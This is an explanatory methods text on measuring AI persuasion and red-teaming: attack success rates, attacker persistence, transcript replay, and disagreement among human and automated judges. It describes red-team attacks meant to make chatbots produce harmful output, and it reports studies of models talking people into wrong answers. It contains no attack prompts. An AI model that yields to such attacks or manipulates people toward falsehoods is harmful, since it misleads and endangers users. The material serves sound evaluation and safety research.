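Researchers sometimes reuse the human reference group from an earlier study. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues tested another model, DeepSeek v3, and compared it with the human persuaders from their first study, using only the types of question that both studies had included. Quiz takers followed DeepSeek's wrong advice 34.7% of the time and the human persuaders' wrong advice 28.2% of the time. The comparison assumes that the two groups of quiz takers were equally easy to persuade. Both studies also had people who took the quiz alone, and their scores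 on the shared questions could show whether the groups were equally knowledgeable, but not whether they were equally persuadable.

### Can a questionnaire measure persuadability?

If a short questionnaire could measure how persuadable people are, evaluators could use it to adjust for differences between panels. Jones and colleagues tried an established one, the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale, in three of their experiments. Within each experiment, scores were weakly and inconsistently related to persuasion. When they pooled the three, people who scored one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points more likely to be persuaded. Most of this difference came from questions about how much people enjoy thinking hard, and those who enjoyed it more were harder to persuade.

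With an effect of that size, a model's success rate would differ by only about 2 percentage points between two panels half a standard deviation apart on the scale, so reweighting the panels, as in post-stratification, would change little. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after the conversations, and someone who had just given in to a chatbot may have described themselves as easier to persuade. Evaluators who use such a scale should therefore give it before the conversations.

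Confidence in the starting answer was a much better predictor. Among people who had first answered correctly, the estimated chance that a model would talk them out of that answer was 82% if they were 50% confident and 60% if they were 90% confident. Measuring confidence takes one extra question, which evaluators can ask about the specific topic under discussion, whereas a general scale has to cover every kind of persuasion.

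Aldahoul and colleagues found no sign that familiarity with AI, news consumption or interest in politics affected how far voters moved, though they had expected all three to matter. People did move less when a model argued against their own party. That seems to conflict with the finding that Britons moved more when GPT-5 disagreed with them. People may defend a party more stubbornly than an opinion about space exploration, or regression to the mean may have exaggerated the British result. An untreated group in the British study would have helped to separate these explanations.

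## Judging attack success in red-teaming

Persuasion studies measure how far a system moves people. In red-teaming, people try to move the system by getting it to produce something harmful, and the evaluator reports the share of attempts that succeeded. This attack success rate depends on how weak the system is, how skilled and persistent the attackers are, and how harmful an output must be before a judge counts it. A logistic model of a single attempt has a term for the system, the attacker and the judge:

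log odds of a recorded success = system's weakness + attacker's skill − judge's threshold

Suppose a chatbot has a weakness of −1:

| Attacker's skill | Judge's threshold | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.5 | 18% |
| 0 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 1.5 | +0.5 | 50% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 73% |

The chatbot is the same in every row, so a rate of 18% or 73% means little without a description of the attackers and judges.

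Persistence matters because each attempt is another chance to succeed. If attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who stops after three will succeed 27% of the time, and one who stops after 20 will succeed 88% of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in a published comparison of two automated attack methods, with success rates of 31% and 89%. The first method's rate came from one response per goal. The second method's rate came from generating 392 responses per goal and scoring the most promising one. If each response had only a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The two rates therefore can't show which method works better. An evaluator should give all attackers the same number of attempts, or record and analyse each attempt separately.

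### Assigning attackers and judges

When the same people attack every system, their general skill cancels out of the difference in log odds of success between systems, as judges' severity does when the same judges rate every system. An attacker's particular skill against one system does not cancel, so the evaluator still needs many attackers. As in the Rasch model, the percentage-point difference in success rates depends on the attackers' general skill.

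The evaluator should hide the systems' names, because people may give up early on a system with a reputation for safety. The evaluator should also balance the order in which people attack the systems, because attackers learn as they go. Balancing won't be enough if people learn more about system B from attacking system A than they learn about A from attacking B. If the order was random, the evaluator can check for this by comparing results from only the first system each person attacked.

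Attackers shouldn't be the only judges of their own success. When they are, their skill and their threshold for calling an attack successful affect the data only through the difference between the two. Someone with a skill of 1 and a threshold of 0 will report the same success rate as someone with a skill of 0 and a threshold of −1, who is worse at attacking but less strict. This difference cancels out of comparisons between systems if the same people attack every system, but the evaluator still can't tell how often the systems produced anything that others would call harmful.

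Separate judges solve this problem if they don't know which system they are reading, each of them rates transcripts from every system, and several of them rate the same transcripts. The analyst can then fit a logistic model:

success ~ system + (system | attacker) + (system | judge) + (system | goal) + (1 | transcript)

The model includes the goal, which is what the attacker was trying to obtain, because some goals are harder than others. The last term accounts for several judges having read the same conversation.

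### Replaying old transcripts

A cheaper method is to replay old transcripts by sending one system the messages that people wrote to another. Every system gets the same messages, so differences between attackers can't affect the comparison. Replaying is also a good way to check whether a developer has fixed a known fault.

Replayed attack messages can't adapt to the new system. An attacker's fourth message, for example, responded to the old system's third answer and may make no sense after a different answer. Chouldechova and colleagues treat attacks developed on the target system and attacks transferred from another system as different conditions. The success rate of replayed attacks on a new system is therefore not comparable with the rate live attackers achieved against the old one.

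Replaying only the successful attacks introduces another bias. Suppose every attack in a collection has a 30% chance of working on the old system, whose answers vary from run to run. If the evaluator keeps the successes and replays them on the unchanged system, about 30% will work again, which looks like a fall from 100%. The evaluator should replay all the attacks, including the failures, on both the old and new systems, and have the same judges rate both sets of answers. Even then, a low success rate on the new system shows only that it resists these messages. If the transcripts were public, its developers may have trained it on them.

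### Attackers who rated themselves

An early study at the AI company Anthropic used some of these safeguards. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues had 324 American crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on language models of three sizes, each in four versions with different safety measures. The researchers assigned models to attackers at random and didn't tell them which model they had. At each turn, attackers saw two responses and chose the more harmful, so they had two chances to get a harmful response. They rated their own success from 0 to 4, and reported succeeding about 35% of the time.

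To check these ratings, three reviewers read each of 1,000 transcripts. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. Ganguli and colleagues call these levels of agreement poor to fair. They deliberately left "harmful" undefined, so the reviewers may have applied different definitions. Some attacks also asked for technical information that the attackers and reviewers may not have known enough to assess.

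The conclusions depended on the measure used. Larger models were not clearly easier or harder to attack, according to the attackers' ratings. But among models trained with human feedback, the larger ones were harder to attack according to an automated harmlessness score. Anthropic had trained those models to raise that same score, so the score may have been biased in their favour.

About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attacks, and some attackers were much more effective than others. Ganguli and colleagues therefore fitted a mixed model with a separate intercept for each attacker, and their main findings held. This adjusts for an attacker's general skill, but not for being especially good at attacking one type of model.

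### Matching judges to the people under attack

In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) had different people attack the chatbot and judge the attacks. The 225 attackers held 8,360 conversations with it, each trying to make it break an assigned rule. Two other people then rated on a four-point scale whether it had broken the rule, and explained their ratings. If the two ratings differed by at least two points, an arbitrator read the conversation and both explanations before giving a third rating.

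When an attack targeted a demographic group, the judges normally belonged to that group. The researchers argue that members know more about the insults and stereotypes aimed at them, and have a stronger claim to decide what is offensive. They also collected some ratings from outsiders for comparison. Group members said the chatbot had broken the rule in 45% of cases. For outsiders, the paper's text gives 30%, but its table gives 39% overall and 41% for each of the two rules involved, hate speech and stereotypes. The gap was therefore probably about 5 points, not 15. It was significant for hate speech but not for stereotypes. Differences between the conversations may have contributed to the gap, because most conversations had ratings from only one group.

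The researchers matched half of the attackers in the same way, but this made no significant difference to their success. The evidence therefore supports matching the judges more than matching the attackers.

Krippendorff's alpha for the judges' ratings was only 0.50. Their explanations showed that some had interpreted the rules differently. For example, they disagreed about whether a stereotype in a fictional story broke a rule, and whether the chatbot was to blame when the attacker had told it what view to take. A company can settle such questions in its guidelines. If it hasn't, an arbitrator can decide, but the arbitrator also has a personal threshold for what counts as a violation. Having a second arbitrator judge some of the same conversations would show how much the outcome depends on who arbitrates.

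### How much people differ about chatbot safety

STAR used a few judges per conversation. To study how people's ratings differ, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) had 123 Americans of various ages and ethnicities rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. The researchers removed 19 judges for careless work, leaving 104. Another 173 people in India and the United States rated parts of a second set of 990 conversations, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings.

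In the smaller set, judges answered 16 questions about each conversation, and the researchers counted a judge as rating the conversation unsafe if any answer was "yes". This rule lowers the threshold for an unsafe rating, so a judge who wrongly answered "yes" to 1% of questions, independently, would rate about 15% of harmless conversations unsafe.

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analysed both sets in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, using models that included a term for each judge and each conversation. Their estimates imply that differences between judges accounted for about 28% of the variation in the tendency to answer "unsafe", and differences between conversations for about 32%. If a typical judge has a 30% chance of calling a conversation unsafe, a judge one standard deviation more inclined to do so has a 63% chance, and a judge one standard deviation less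 inclined has an 8% chance.

Some of these differences between judges followed demographic lines. Younger judges called more conversations unsafe. South Asian women called conversations unsafe more often than White judges did, and East Asian women less often. In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Seventy percent of the Black judges called this conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the White judges. Homan and colleagues chose it as an illustration, so the gap is not typical.

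Later work confirms that demographic groups differ, but group membership explains little of the variation between individuals. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) applied similar models to several safety datasets. Demographic traits improved the fit in all but two datasets, but reduced the variance between judges by only 5.25% on average. Cultural region reduced it by 5.08%. Matching two panels on age and ethnicity therefore does not control for differences between individual judges as well as having the same people judge every system.

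### A lower threshold or a different view of harm

Judges with different thresholds may agree about which outputs are worse. Judges with different views of harm would put the outputs in a different order. Suppose that 100 attacks on chatbot A produce 20 ethnic stereotypes and 5 pieces of dangerous medical advice, while 100 attacks on B produce 5 stereotypes and 15 pieces of dangerous advice. Three panels judge the results:

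| Panel | Stereotypes counted as harmful | Dangerous advice counted as harmful | A's rate | B's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Low threshold | 90% | 90% | 22.5% | 18% |
| Different view | 30% | 90% | 10.5% | 15% |

The first two panels report very different rates but agree that system A is worse. The third panel finds system B worse because it takes stereotypes less seriously than the other two do. Subtracting each panel's threshold would correct the difference in rates between the first two panels, but not the third panel's reversed ranking. A difference in thresholds alone can also reverse a ranking if one system fails often but mildly and the other fails rarely but seriously.

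If two judges differ only in threshold, the one with the lower threshold should flag everything the other flags, apart from slips. The DICES experts and the majority vote of ordinary judges came fairly close to this pattern. In 30% of conversations the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts therefore seem mainly to have had a lower threshold, although majority voting exaggerates the gap because a conversation that 45% of people call unsafe counts as safe.

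Other differences between groups seem to reflect different views of harm more. In STAR, group members more often objected to indirect references and flattering stereotypes, while outsiders more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something the user had said. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) reports that younger people found bias in AI-generated images that older people and experts did not, and that women found violence in images that men and experts did not. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) simulated five-person panels from different groups. South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged 24 to 28 images in the "bias" category that panels of other people had marked safe. For explicit and violent images, age made no large difference.

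An analyst can test for both kinds of difference by estimating a separate threshold and response to severity for each judge. Homan and colleagues did this, using experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation was. The estimated chance that an Indigenous judge would say "unsafe" rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while for White judges it rose only 11 points. But only ten judges identified as Indigenous, so this is weak evidence about the group.

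*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi et al., 2025) measures whether a judge tends to give higher scores to outputs that trained raters, or other members of the public, call unsafe. It also measures how well the scores separate safe outputs from unsafe ones. A judge who uses only the extremes of the scale can still separate the two well. A judge who does badly on both measures may be careless or have a different view of harm, and having the judge rate some items twice would help to show which.

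### When the choice of judge changes the result

Many red-teaming studies use software to decide whether an attack succeeded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Thirteen of the 76 used human judges, often together with automated ones.

The researchers then applied eight automated judges to the same outputs, which came from two attack methods and two of Meta's language models, Llama-2 and Llama-3. All eight found one method far more effective than the other. For the less effective method, the first author also labelled the 1,040 responses by hand:

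| Judge | Llama-2 success rate | Llama-3 success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

Llama-3 looked more robust when the HarmBench classifier judged the responses, and Llama-2 looked more robust when OpenAI Moderation did. Only the difference under OpenAI Moderation remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 Llama-3 responses that the single human annotator called harmful, mostly misinformation. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the annotator considered harmless, nearly all of them refusals to help with dangerous requests. Flagging a refusal is plainly an error, but some of the disagreement about misinformation may come from different definitions of harm. One person's labels can't settle which responses should count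 as harmful.

The attack success rate also depends on the cut-off score. One automated judge scored the responses from 1 to 5. The rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s counted.

The eight judges were unanimous on 928 of the 1,040 responses, nearly all of them harmless. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator called harmful. When attacks rarely succeed, the success rate depends mostly on such borderline cases. Messing found even larger differences on another safety benchmark, where the choice of judge model accounted for 43.8% of the variance in verdicts.

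### Correcting for judges' errors

If a rule or policy defines harm, an evaluator can estimate how often judges misapply it and correct the success rate. Sensitivity here means the share of harmful outputs that judges flag, and specificity the share of harmless outputs that they clear. The expected rate is then

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose that 12.5% of attacks really succeed. Judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% will report 0.9 × 12.5% + 0.1 × 87.5% = 20%. Judges with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% will report 29%. Both panels report too high a rate, because most attacks fail and even a small share of errors on these failures produces many false successes. Solving for the true rate gives

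true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the first panel, this is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 12.5%.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of the judges' errors. If the evaluator measured the first panel's specificity on 100 outputs known to be harmless, its 95% interval would run from about 84% to 96%, and the corrected success rate could be from 5% to 19%. The formula is also limited to single outputs. If an attack counts as successful when judges flag any of ten responses, judges with 90% specificity who err independently on each response will record a success 65% of the time even when all ten are harmless.

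Judges can also make different errors on different systems. If they have the first panel's error rates on A's outputs and the second panel's on B's, they will report 20% for A and 29% for B, although both have a true rate of 12.5%. This can happen even when judges are equally accurate on both systems. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems that fail half the time, but reports failure rates of 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which automated judges often mistook a safe kind of response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one. An evaluator therefore has to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each system.

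The main objection to this correction is that it assumes there is a correct answer about harm. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly warn that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until someone has defined success. The 30% of conversations that only the DICES experts called unsafe are misses by the public if the experts' verdict is the standard, but false alarms by the experts if the public's verdict is. The correction makes sense for a company enforcing a written policy, because trained reviewers can supply the correct answers. But if an evaluator wants to know how much of a system's output people find harmful, legitimate disagreement is part of the result, and correcting it towards an expert's verdict would remove what the study set out to measure.
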